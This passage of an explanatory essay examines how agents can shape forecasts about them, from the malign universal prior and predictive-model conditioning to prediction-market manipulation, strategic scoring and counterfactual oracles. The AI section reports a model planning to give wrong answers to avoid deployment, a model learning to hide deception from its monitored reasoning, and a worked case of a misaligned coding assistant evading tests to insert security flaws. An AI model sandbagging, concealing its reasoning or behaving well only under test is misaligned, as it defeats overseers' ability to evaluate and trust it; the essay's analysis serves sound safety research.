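The limit on errors is a more serious constraint, because a program that makes a definite wrong prediction loses all its weight. But the limit is loose. If the shortest honest program is a million bytes long, the limit allows up to 8 million errors and doesn't restrict when they occur. Commenters on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) disagree about how much protection the limit gives. One points out that a similar limit holds for a computable version of the method, which considers only programs up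 to a certain length and running time. Another replies that a program with goals can wait for the moment when an error is most useful. It can also make false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. For example, if a forecast of disaster persuades a government not to go to war, no data will refute the forecast.

However, the agents' opportunities should become rarer. Wyeth argues that only a limited number of moments are simple enough to pick out as pivotal, so if these pass without interference, a predictor will eventually learn not to expect any. He adds that this could take many years.

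Civilisations with different goals might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that they could take turns at random. If 100 of them had equal weight, each could try to influence a given decision with 1% probability and would expect to control about 1% of the decisions. This assumes that the civilisations would settle on the same arrangement even though they can't communicate.

### Could the agents understand the predictor?

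The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, questions whether the agents could know what to output. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. Although they could influence it, they therefore couldn't tell which influence would help them. They can simulate only people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence those people's predictions. A practical method has to produce answers in a reasonable time, so it would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until a civilisation evolves is extremely slow.

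Another difficulty is that the agents cannot simulate the predictor fast enough. The predictor runs many programs, including the agents' own, so a full simulation of it contains a copy of the agents' universe. This copy always runs more slowly than the original, so by the time the agents see which output they need to control, they have already produced it.

One commenter replies that influence doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without simulating the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist answers that rough knowledge isn't always good enough. In some physical systems, a seemingly negligible effect, such as that of the thin layer of air around an aeroplane wing, changes the overall behaviour. nostalgebraist expects the same problem here, because the agents are reasoning about a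 system that contains them. The commenter's example shows that partial knowledge can be enough for manipulation, but the expert has dealt with governments before, while the agents would have to work out our history from first principles.

A predictor could also penalise slow programs, as the "speed prior" does. Xu thinks this might reduce the agents' weight, although a universe with very fast agents could still dominate. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger extends beyond the universal prior to any predictor that favours simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and is intelligent enough to work out which kinds of civilisation might be simulating it.

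Wyeth changed his mind because of the second of these conditions. He had thought that if the universal prior gave significant probability to a simulation, people should too, so there was no attack. He now accepts that the universal prior contains a mistake that people don't make. It doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so it assigns no more probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors than from the inside of a star. Specifying the sensors as the source therefore takes extra bits. Agents that care only about influencing decision-makers would explain why the data come from there, and the bits this saves may offset those needed to describe the agents' universe.

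Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The agents' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and provide a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals, and the predictor has to be able to reason about them. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

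Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without programs or bits. He imagines that humanity has built an oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. An alien civilisation demands territory. The government asks the oracle whether, ten years from now, the president will approve of the decision if the government goes to war, and whether the president will approve if it gives in.

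By ordinary reasoning, the oracle expects humanity to win the war and the president to be satisfied. But it also reasons that simulating an oracle in this situation takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for each real one. The simulators probably want to influence real oracles that reason the same way. The oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among possible civilisations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would show a simulated oracle a satisfied president if humanity gave in and a dissatisfied one if it went to war. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will be satisfied if humanity gives in, and a real government surrenders the territory.

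Matolcsi blames this mainly on asking for a probability without considering what is at stake. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 oracles in this position are simulated, and the real decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one. The chance of being in the real case is 0.1%, but that case accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake. A government that cared about the consequences would act as if the situation were real.

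Cohen and Hutter use a similar conclusion as an objection. If explanations with hidden intelligent beings were the simplest, they argue, people should believe that such beings had produced everything people observe in their lives. Matolcsi more or less accepts this conclusion. He thinks he is probably in a simulation whenever he writes about simulations, but he would still bet as if he weren't, because money is worth most if the world is real. He also concedes that the argument probably doesn't matter in practice, at least in the intermediate term.

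The oracle makes this mistake only if it lets the simulators' wishes affect its answer. An agent that refuses blackmail as a policy might ignore those wishes, so simulating it would achieve nothing. But Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that this kind of refusal is hard to build into a system whose only task is to predict.

### Predicting what a future AI would write

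Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more concrete route that doesn't require other universes. They consider a language model that predicts what text would appear on the internet under given circumstances. A user who wants help with AI safety might ask it for a research paper from several years in the future that solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The model must then predict who will have written the paper. If the most likely author is a misaligned AI, the best prediction is whatever that AI would write.

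A future AI could write a paper designed to manipulate anyone who reads a prediction of it today. A model that predicted the paper accurately would then reproduce the AI's message before the AI existed. The AI has a reason to target today's readers only if it treats the earlier prediction as depending on its choice, as a functional reasoner does in Newcomb's problem. But it might also publish misleading research to deceive people in its own time, and an accurate model would reproduce that too.

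The model only needs to account for the possibility of a misaligned AI that might try to deceive people. It doesn't need to be superintelligent or to have seen any text by such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Taking that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the imitation would be imperfect.

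Better prediction makes the problem worse. As AI systems improve, they write more of the text that models learn from, so any given text is more likely to come from an AI. High quality also becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by computers. A more accurate model also reproduces a manipulative text more faithfully, while a weak model might lose the details that make the text persuasive.

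The request itself can greatly increase the danger. Suppose a model thinks there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI will be writing alignment research by a certain date. It expects such an AI to produce a convincing solution half the time, and human researchers to produce one 1% of the time if there is no such AI. Once a user asks for a convincing solution, the probability that the AI wrote it is

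(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

Predicting the work of future AIs is fairly safe if those AIs are likely to be aligned, but dangerous if they are likely to be misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that asking a model for such predictions doesn't reduce the overall risk from AI unless the user can steer the model away from predicting the work of misaligned AIs.

### Choosing the circumstances

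Users can try to do this by changing the circumstances they describe to the model. Hubinger and colleagues examine several such conditions and some related precautions, and find a weakness in each.

| Proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Most useful answers can't take this form, and a valid proof might still manipulate its readers |
| Describe a world with little AI, for example after a disaster at chip factories | The model may think that a hidden AI already exists |
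| Train only on old data and predict no later than the present | The model has less to learn from and can answer fewer questions |
| Describe a world where developers use a safer way of building AI | The user has to know which methods are safer |
| Ask the model which conditions to use | A misaligned AI might be the predicted author of that answer too |
| Split the work into many short predictions | Each prediction adds another chance of imitating a misaligned AI |
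| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may remain, and an AI could persuade people to write what it wants |
| Ask only for work that people could plausibly do | The user gives up any abilities beyond the human level |

The second proposal fails if the described world is too unlikely. A user can only give the model observations suggesting that no powerful AI exists, such as news reports, and a superintelligent AI might be able to fake those. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to there already being such an AI that would certainly produce the reports the user describes. If the reports would otherwise have a 1% chance of appearing, they raise the model's probability of a hidden AI to about 9%. If they would otherwise have a 1 in 100,000 chance, they raise it to 99%. Adding reassuring but improbable details can therefore make the prediction more dangerous.

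This calculation assumes that the AI would want to produce exactly those reports. If it would do so only 1% of the time, the two figures fall to about 0.1% and 50%. The user can then safely describe less likely worlds, but there is still a limit to how unlikely they can be.

Short predictions avoid extremely unlikely events, since each covers only a small advance. But if each has an independent 0.1% chance of imitating a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is 63%. Feeding each answer into the next request doesn't help, because a year's research that appears overnight suggests that an AI wrote it.

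Hubinger and colleagues don't expect any of this to work at every level of ability. They hope careful conditions can make it safe to request anything that a highly capable group of people could achieve in about five years. A request for more than that implies an AI author. Leaving a forecast unread can stop it from influencing events, but people eventually have to read any research they request.

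### What applies to today's language models

The universal prior poorly describes how developers train language models. Training adjusts a network of fixed size, which has limited time to compute each word and can't simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve. The model could still reason about simulators in general terms, as Matolcsi's oracle does. Xu notes that Christiano applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, and Kosoy agrees that it could apply to them. None of them gives an example of a hypothetical simulator influencing a real model.

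Hubinger and colleagues think the risk depends on what a model has learned to predict. If it predicts the text that a particular physical process collects from the internet, text in a simulation is irrelevant. If it predicts any stream of data that matches what it has seen, that data could come from a simulation. Developers can't rule this out with a prompt, because a simulator could reproduce any prompt. A model might never represent the possibility, since doing so wouldn't improve its performance in training, but Hubinger and colleagues think developers would need to examine the model's internals to be confident of that.

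Cohen and Hutter argue that we needn't worry about models that imitate people, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and a model that did so would be imitating humans very badly. This argument is strongest for a model trained only on human behaviour and weaker for one that also learns from text written by AIs, because an accurate imitation of a misaligned AI could be dangerous.

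A model has to do much less to be at risk of imitating an AI author, since it only has to infer who probably wrote a text. In a test by Hubinger and colleagues, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models wrote an article about the future of AI and said at the end that an AI writer had written it. This is weak evidence about the model's predictions, because OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

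A language model asked for a text from the future may not try to forecast one. The GPT-3.5 models tended to write as if from the present even when given a future date. One of them often, but not consistently, judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake. A model that treats future dates as fiction is less likely to imitate a future AI, but it may still attribute an implausibly good text to an AI that already exists. The GPT-3.5 models are several generations old, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how current models treat dates.

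Developers now use reinforcement learning to turn language models into assistants and agents. Hubinger and colleagues describe two possible results of this training. The model may still be a predictor that has settled on a certain kind of author, in which case which author it imitates matters as much as before. Or it may no longer be a predictor, in which case carefully describing the circumstances can't make it safe. When a model reasons step by step, it also matters whom it is imitating at each step, because a prompt that calls for excellent reasoning is more likely to make a predictor imitate an AI as AIs become better reasoners than people.

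## Do real agents shape the forecasts made about them?

Real agents, unlike hypothetical ones, leave a record of what they did. Politicians, executives and traders have interfered with prediction markets, and people facing a credit check or an insurance quote can change the data used to score them. AI models can influence the result of a safety test if they detect that they are being tested. In each case, the agent may have changed its behaviour or only how it appeared to the forecaster.

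### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents amounts to a public forecast of about 60%. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026 (Dai, Jia and Yu, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026).

Some contracts depend on what one person does, such as those in mention markets, where people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word. On 30 October 2025, at the end of an earnings call, Coinbase's chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been following the bets on what he would say, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that $84,000 was at stake. Nearly all of it was on Kalshi,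 with roughly $4,000 on Polymarket, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*.

Armstrong did say the words, but the influence ran mainly from the forecast to him, because he got the list from the market. Anyone who had bet against those words lost, because he could settle the question in a few seconds by saying them.

George Santos, a former US congressman, traded on his own behaviour. On 31 July 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. The contract was on whether Santos would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

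1. From 12 to 22 February, Santos bought Yes contracts.
2. On 22 February, he asked on X which suit he should wear to the address. The Yes price rose sharply within hours, and he sold at a profit.
3. On 23 February, he called his trip a nightmare and suggested that bad weather might lead to a cancellation, and the Yes price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would attend, and it rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying No contracts.
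4. On 24 February, he posted that he was watching the address on an airport television. The No price rose, and he sold at a profit.

Santos gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. He did not admit the findings, according to PoliticsNY's *Ex-Rep. George Santos to pay $35K to settle illegal trading probe* (2026).

The CFTC described his attendance as an event he "controlled" (Foley & Lardner, 2026), but he made his money from changes in what other traders believed. Both times he sold after a post had moved the price, so he needed people to change their forecast but didn't need the contract to pay out. The CFTC found that some of his posts were misleading, so he mostly changed what he seemed likely to do. He did miss the address, but it is less clear whether his bets contributed to his absence.

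### Rules against betting on oneself

Insider-trading laws don't fit such cases well. Akin explains that Santos could not misappropriate information about his own plans, which is presumably why the CFTC charged him with manipulation instead. An aide who traded on the same information could have faced an insider-trading charge.

Kalshi's own, much broader rule bans anyone with any influence over an event from trading on it, even if they don't use that influence. Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 for trading on the candidate's own race, and a candidate in Virginia's Democratic Senate primary $6,229.30. It suspended both for five years. No US exchange had disciplined anyone for alleged manipulation of an event contract before 25 February 2026, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. But a ban on trading doesn't stop a speaker who holds no contracts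 from settling a market by reading out a list.

US law also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and the CFTC has applied this test more strictly over the past year. In March 2026, its staff warned of a heightened risk when a sports contract depends on what one person or a small group does (Alston & Bird, 2026). In August, federal officials began investigating mention markets (Allyn, *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy*, 2026), and Kalshi suspended its sports mention markets (Crowdfund Insider, *Kalshi Suspends Sports Mention Markets Amid CFTC Review of Manipulation Risks*).

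In September, CFTC staff told exchanges that contracts on whether a person will say a word or attend an event are presumptively open to manipulation, so exchanges now have to make a stronger case for listing them (Tupikova, *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*, 2026). In November, Kalshi paused its markets on what President Trump will say after the CFTC ordered it to, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. While those markets are paused, they produce no forecast for him to influence.

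### Moving the price and moving the outcome

Someone who wants to look likely to succeed can also buy contracts on their own success. Politicians have often bet on themselves for this reason. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that the effects of such purchases can last, though many economists had expected other traders to undo them quickly. In 817 markets on the platform Manifold, the researchers randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. Other traders pushed the prices part of the way back, fastest in the first week, but a difference was still visible after 60 days.

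Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or if another platform offered a forecast of the same event. Small pushes may last longer than large ones because they leave the price plausible. Manifold's traders could only donate their winnings to charity, but a follow-up with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars had broadly similar results. These bets changed the forecast without changing the event.

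Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study traders who can change the event itself. Alice and Bob each have some private information and will each vote 0 or 1. The contract's final value v is the average of their votes. Before voting, Alice can trade, and then Bob can trade if he turns up. In one version, a trader who moves the price from p to p′ earns

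(v − p)² − (v − p′)²,

so trades that bring the price closer to the final value make money. The price starts at 0.5.

Suppose Alice raises the price to p. She will then vote 1, because that makes her trade more profitable whatever Bob does. Bob can vote 1 as well, which makes v equal to 1, and move the price to 1, earning (1 − p)². Or he can vote 0, which makes v equal to 0.5, and move the price back to 0.5, earning (p − 0.5)². Voting with Alice pays him more if p is below 0.75.

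| Alice's price | Bob's vote | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Alice therefore stops at 0.75, the highest price at which Bob is willing to join her. They share the profit without having made any agreement, and Bob votes 1 even if his own information favours 0. Alice would choose 0.75 for a wide range of beliefs, so her price carries almost no information about what she knows.

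Bob votes honestly when he has no bet, so the price is informative only if he is unlikely to trade. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours 1, she sets an honest price only if he stays out of the market more than about 95% of the time. The votes are actual behaviour, so the final price is always right when Bob trades, but the market has changed how people vote instead of revealing what they know.

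### Manipulating the price of Bitcoin

Dai and colleagues found evidence of outcome manipulation on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Anyone who holds the contract can try to win by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window closes. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 of these contracts and, on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, $3.15 million of Bitcoin.

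After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was nearly even, which is when a small push is most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas news about Bitcoin's value would have had a lasting effect.

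Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When late trading in these windows ran against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over two months, 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

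Some of these figures may overstate the manipulation. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, so some of them may just have been lucky. A burst of honest trading can also overturn a bet that looked nearly certain. The price reversals are stronger evidence, and so is the comparison with Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, where late trading rose by only about 7% and the price didn't reverse.

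Like the ride-hailing drivers whom Zrnic and colleagues describe, these traders caused a real but temporary change. They moved the price of Bitcoin, which made the price a less accurate measure of what Bitcoin was worth.

### Scoring and screening

Banks, insurers and employers use formulas to predict how people will behave. In research on strategic classification, people know the formula and can spend money or effort to change the features it uses. Early models treated every such change as gaming, like opening extra credit cards to raise a credit score.

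*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) considers people whose efforts to get a better forecast may also improve the outcome. In its example, a car insurer charges less to drivers who have taken a driving course. If the course only attracts people who were already careful, taking it for the discount is gaming. But if it teaches people to drive more safely, the discount reduces accidents and the insurer's forecast stays accurate.

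A simplified version of their model shows how the two effects can mix. Suppose new drivers can put effort into a demanding course or an easy one. Each unit of effort adds one point to their training record, but only effort in the demanding course also adds a point of skill, which saves the insurer $100 in claims. The insurer sees the record but not the skill. Putting e units of effort into a course costs the driver 50e² dollars.

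Past drivers took only the demanding course, so the insurer concludes that each point on the record is worth $100 and offers a discount of $100 per point. For each course, the driver then chooses e to maximise 100e − 50e², which gives e = 1. The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

| Discount | Effort in demanding course | Effort in easy course | Total discount | Reduction in claims |
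|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per point on the record | 1 | 1 | $200 | $100 |
| $50 per point on the record | 0.5 | 0.5 | $50 | $50 |
| $100 per point of skill on a road test | 1 | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Under the original rule, drivers become safer, but the insurer gives away twice as much in discounts as it saves. Halving the discount makes the forecast accurate, but drivers learn only half as much. If a road test could measure skill directly, it would avoid this conflict.

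Shavit and colleagues distinguish three goals for a scoring rule, which can conflict: predicting outcomes accurately, encouraging people to improve, and learning which features cause the outcome. The insurer can't easily tell from old data which features are causes, but it can find out by changing the discount and recording how drivers respond and what accidents they later have. Each new rule is an experiment, and the insurer has to use some poor rules along the way. The method assumes that effects are linear and that a fixed share of people respond optimally, and the paper does not measure how much real driving courses reduce accidents.

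Polymarket's Bitcoin contract provides field data on how much changing a formula can reduce gaming. Here the feature is the closing price, and the cost is what a trader loses by pushing it. From 14 August 2026, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before Polymarket began changing the rule. In an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000.

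Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because Dai and colleagues chose these accounts for their earlier profits. But late trades against the favoured side also no longer won unusually often, and this result doesn't depend on the choice of accounts. The traders don't seem to have adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

### AI systems under test

A safety test forecasts how an AI model will behave once people use it. A model that recognises the test can appear safer during it without behaving more safely in use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully controlled their emissions only while being tested.

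Kovařík and colleagues describe a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in which the documentation said that a high score in biology would prevent the model's deployment. The model at first planned to give some wrong answers, but then reasoned that this might really be a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Its suspicion seems to have been part of the reason it answered honestly, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do if it suspected nothing.

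Kovařík and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers penalised an OpenAI model for reasoning that revealed deception. The model eventually learned to keep signs of deception out of its reasoning while continuing the unwanted behaviour. This made its reasoning less useful for forecasting what it would do.

Such episodes show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues judged that models' scores were neither trivial nor impressive on benchmarks of situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances. They expected the scores to improve, and models have advanced considerably since. Better AI may also help developers build more realistic tests, and it isn't clear whether this will outweigh models' growing ability to recognise them.

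A large number of tests can fail to catch a misaligned agent even if it can only occasionally tell a test from a real task. For example, a coding assistant might face 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant gains from each security flaw it inserts in a real task but nothing from good behaviour.

| What the assistant can recognise | Chance of passing | Flaws inserted if it passes |
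|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | About 10 |
| 5% of real tasks, and no tests | 100% | About 500 |
| Every test and every real task | 100% | 10,000 |

An assistant that can't recognise any real tasks does best by misbehaving in about 1 in 1,000 tasks. If it can recognise 5% of real tasks, it does better to behave well in all the others, so it passes every test, even if the number of tests is doubled. In this example, it takes this approach if it can recognise more than about 1 in 1,000 real tasks.

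The result is different if some tests are recognisable but real tasks aren't. The assistant then has reason to think that an ordinary-looking task is real, so it may misbehave in a test it fails to recognise, and more tests can help catch it. The effect of testing therefore depends on whether the assistant can recognise tests or real tasks, as well as on how often it does so.

### When behaviour doesn't reveal enough

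A test can also fail to predict an AI's later behaviour when the AI isn't trying to influence the test. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from unlimited data about an AI's decisions and their results. They assume that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was observed, and always chooses what it expects to work best. The observer doesn't know what the AI believes about other settings.

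In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty percent of patients have healthy blood pressure, and among them A works half the time and B always works. Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment after taking that drug.

| Treatment | Known successes among all patients | Possible success rate with the second drug |
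|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% to 100% |

The AI might believe that A would work for 80% of these patients and B for 40%, or that A would work for 20% and B for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite choices. Bellot and colleagues prove that in a case like this an observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than another's worst. If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, for example, A would work for 45% to 55% of patients and B for at least 90%, so the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A.

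Bellot and colleagues also show that you can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. A model that behaves differently after testing may therefore not have recognised the test. It may be acting on beliefs it already had about situations the test didn't include.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now also make many forecasts about people. The blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the field in summer 2026 and concluded that the best AI and human forecasters were too close to rank clearly. These AI systems usually combine a leading language model with software that guides it through a long search for evidence. In the forecasting site Metaculus's spring tournament of about 50 questions, humans came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third. The same AI was around 40th partway through the summer tournament, so luck matters a lot.

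Metaculus's longer-running comparison shows a similar result. After adjustment for the extra software, the trend put the best AIs at about 31 points in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters. AIs were gaining about 0.9 points a month, a rate at which they would catch up around the end of the year. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

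Cheap forecasts make it practical to predict many more people and organisations. When the blog's author asked an AI from the company FutureSearch whether a new project would halve the rate of colds by 2040, the forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. If a forecaster relies on public sources, the people it forecasts can influence it through the sources they write. Santos influenced human traders with a few posts, and an AI that reads the same posts might respond the same way.

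*Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which comes closest to the Coinbase case, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about the words that 50 companies would use on earnings calls. The model received the market price, the previous call's transcript and up to 100 news items, all from at least seven days before the call. Because the market price was one of its inputs, a subject who moved that price might also have moved the model's forecast.

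Neither the Metaculus tournaments nor the GPT-5.1 test measures subjects' attempts to influence the forecaster. Both compare forecasts with what happened. A mismatch could reveal a subject who misled the forecaster, but the comparison can't reveal one who influenced it through real conduct, as the agent does in the commitment game. Naito and Shirado's Newcomb experiment doesn't provide evidence of such attempts either, because the AI predictor its participants faced made no real predictions.

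## Which objectives for AI predictors limit this influence?

Trading bans and better formulas limit what people can do to the forecasts made about them. A developer who builds an AI predictor can also choose what the predictor learns to maximise. Ideally, the objective would meet three conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The forecasts that people act on match what then happens.
- **No steering.** The predictor can't raise its score by making one outcome more likely than another.
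- **A capped gain.** Being predicted gives the agent no more than some stated amount.

If people act on accurate forecasts, the cap on this influence can't be zero, because the agent in the commitment game can then always gain by playing R. A reasonable cap is the Stackelberg value (7/3 in that game), which an agent can reach against a calibrated predictor just by behaving consistently. Ordinary proper scoring rules don't enforce this cap, and once the agent reacts to a published forecast, they reward the predictor both for being inaccurate and for steering the agent.

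### Scoring only unread forecasts

One proposal is to reward the predictor only for forecasts that nobody sees. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for an oracle, an AI that does nothing but answer questions. They assume the worst about it. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape its operators' control, and at least one possible answer would persuade them to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

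1. The oracle writes its answer, and chance decides whether anyone will read it.
2. Usually people will read it. In that case the system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows the answer.
3. Occasionally the system hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

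The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that persuades its readers to release the oracle earns no reward, because I is 0 whenever anyone reads the answer. After an erasure the answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that in machine learning this is ordinary training on a random selection of cases.

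The design removes the reason to steer, but the forecasts people read may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, these profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, a company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast gets a forecast of 6, then makes 7.8 when that forecast is published. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, because the company would then have made 10.5, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

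For some purposes, an oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to use its warnings to prevent the events they describe. The paper's design erases answers only in the model that the oracle plans with, so no real answer has to stay hidden.

An automatic process must be able to settle the questions without the oracle's answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after the answer is erased. The users cannot ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle would anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The same problem arises if another company runs its own oracle on the same question and hides different answers.

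### How an agent can exploit the unread cases

The predicted agent can still gain from this design, and sometimes by more than the Stackelberg value. Suppose forecasts go unread with probability e, and the agent learns whether anyone read the forecast before it acts. Behaving unnaturally in the unread cases costs it c each time. In return, the forecast changes, which earns it b in each case where somebody reads it. An agent that can commit to such a plan in advance gains if

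(1 − e) × b > e × c.

At e = 0.01, the plan is worthwhile even if the cost is almost 99 times the benefit.

Suppose a user of the forecast picks the row in the commitment game. If the user doesn't read the forecast, they play D, as in the ordinary game.

| Agent's plan | Payoff when unread (1%) | Payoff when read (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play L | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Play R when unread, L when read | 0 | 3 | 2.97 |

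Under the second plan, the predictor correctly forecasts R for the unread cases. The user reads "R", plays U and gets nothing, because the agent plays L. Since b is 2 and c is 1, the plan benefits the agent unless at least two-thirds of all forecasts go unread. As with other faked forecasts, a user who understood the plan would go back to D.

An agent that hasn't committed itself has no such reason to play R once it finds that the forecast went unread. R now gives it 0 and L gives it 1, and playing R could have helped only if someone had read the forecast. The agent therefore plays L, the predictor forecasts this, and the forecast is accurate whether or not anyone reads it. An agent that reasons functionally would carry out the plan even without a binding commitment, just as it pays the driver after reaching the city in Parfit's example.

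An agent that can't commit to an action can still influence the predictor through repeated play. If the predictor learns only from cases where no one reads the forecast, the agent can play R in those cases to change later forecasts. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent would give up 1 in each of about 100 unread rounds and, once the predictor had learned, gain 2 in each of the others. The agent sacrifices little for this deception because so few forecasts are scored. If the agent can't tell whether anyone read the forecast, it has to act the same way in both cases and loses this advantage.

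Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. People read all its answers, so it can still pick one that comes true because they read it, such as the name of a share that investors then buy. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend it for questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Splitting a long answer between oracles can undo the protection, because if two oracles each choose half of the answer from a list of 1,024 options, two harmless halves may form a harmful answer. The list limits what the oracle can say, but an agent can still affect which answer it chooses by changing its own conduct.

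### Ignoring the forecast's own effect

Developers can also train a predictor on published forecasts while preventing it from learning to use their effects. Training changes a forecast in small steps, in whichever direction reduces the error. If the agent acts with probability f(q) after a forecast of q, the expected squared error changes with q at the rate

2(q − f(q)) + f′(q) × (1 − 2q).

The fitting term, 2(q − f(q)), comes from fitting the forecast to what the agent does now. The other term, the steering term, comes from changing what the agent does. A stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as constant when calculating a rate of change. Applying one to f(q) removes the steering term and leaves the fitting term.

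When f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, as before, the only accurate forecast is 0.6. At that forecast, the fitting term is zero and the steering term is −0.1. Training with both terms keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 1, whereas a stop-gradient removes the steering term, so the forecast stays at 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for well-behaved scoring rules, the fitting term is zero exactly at the fixed points.

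A predictor that simply retrains on outcomes behaves the same way, but Oesterheld and colleagues describe several ways in which steering can come back:

- Developers let the system try different forecasts and reinforce those that scored well. The system then learns how each forecast scores after people have reacted to it.
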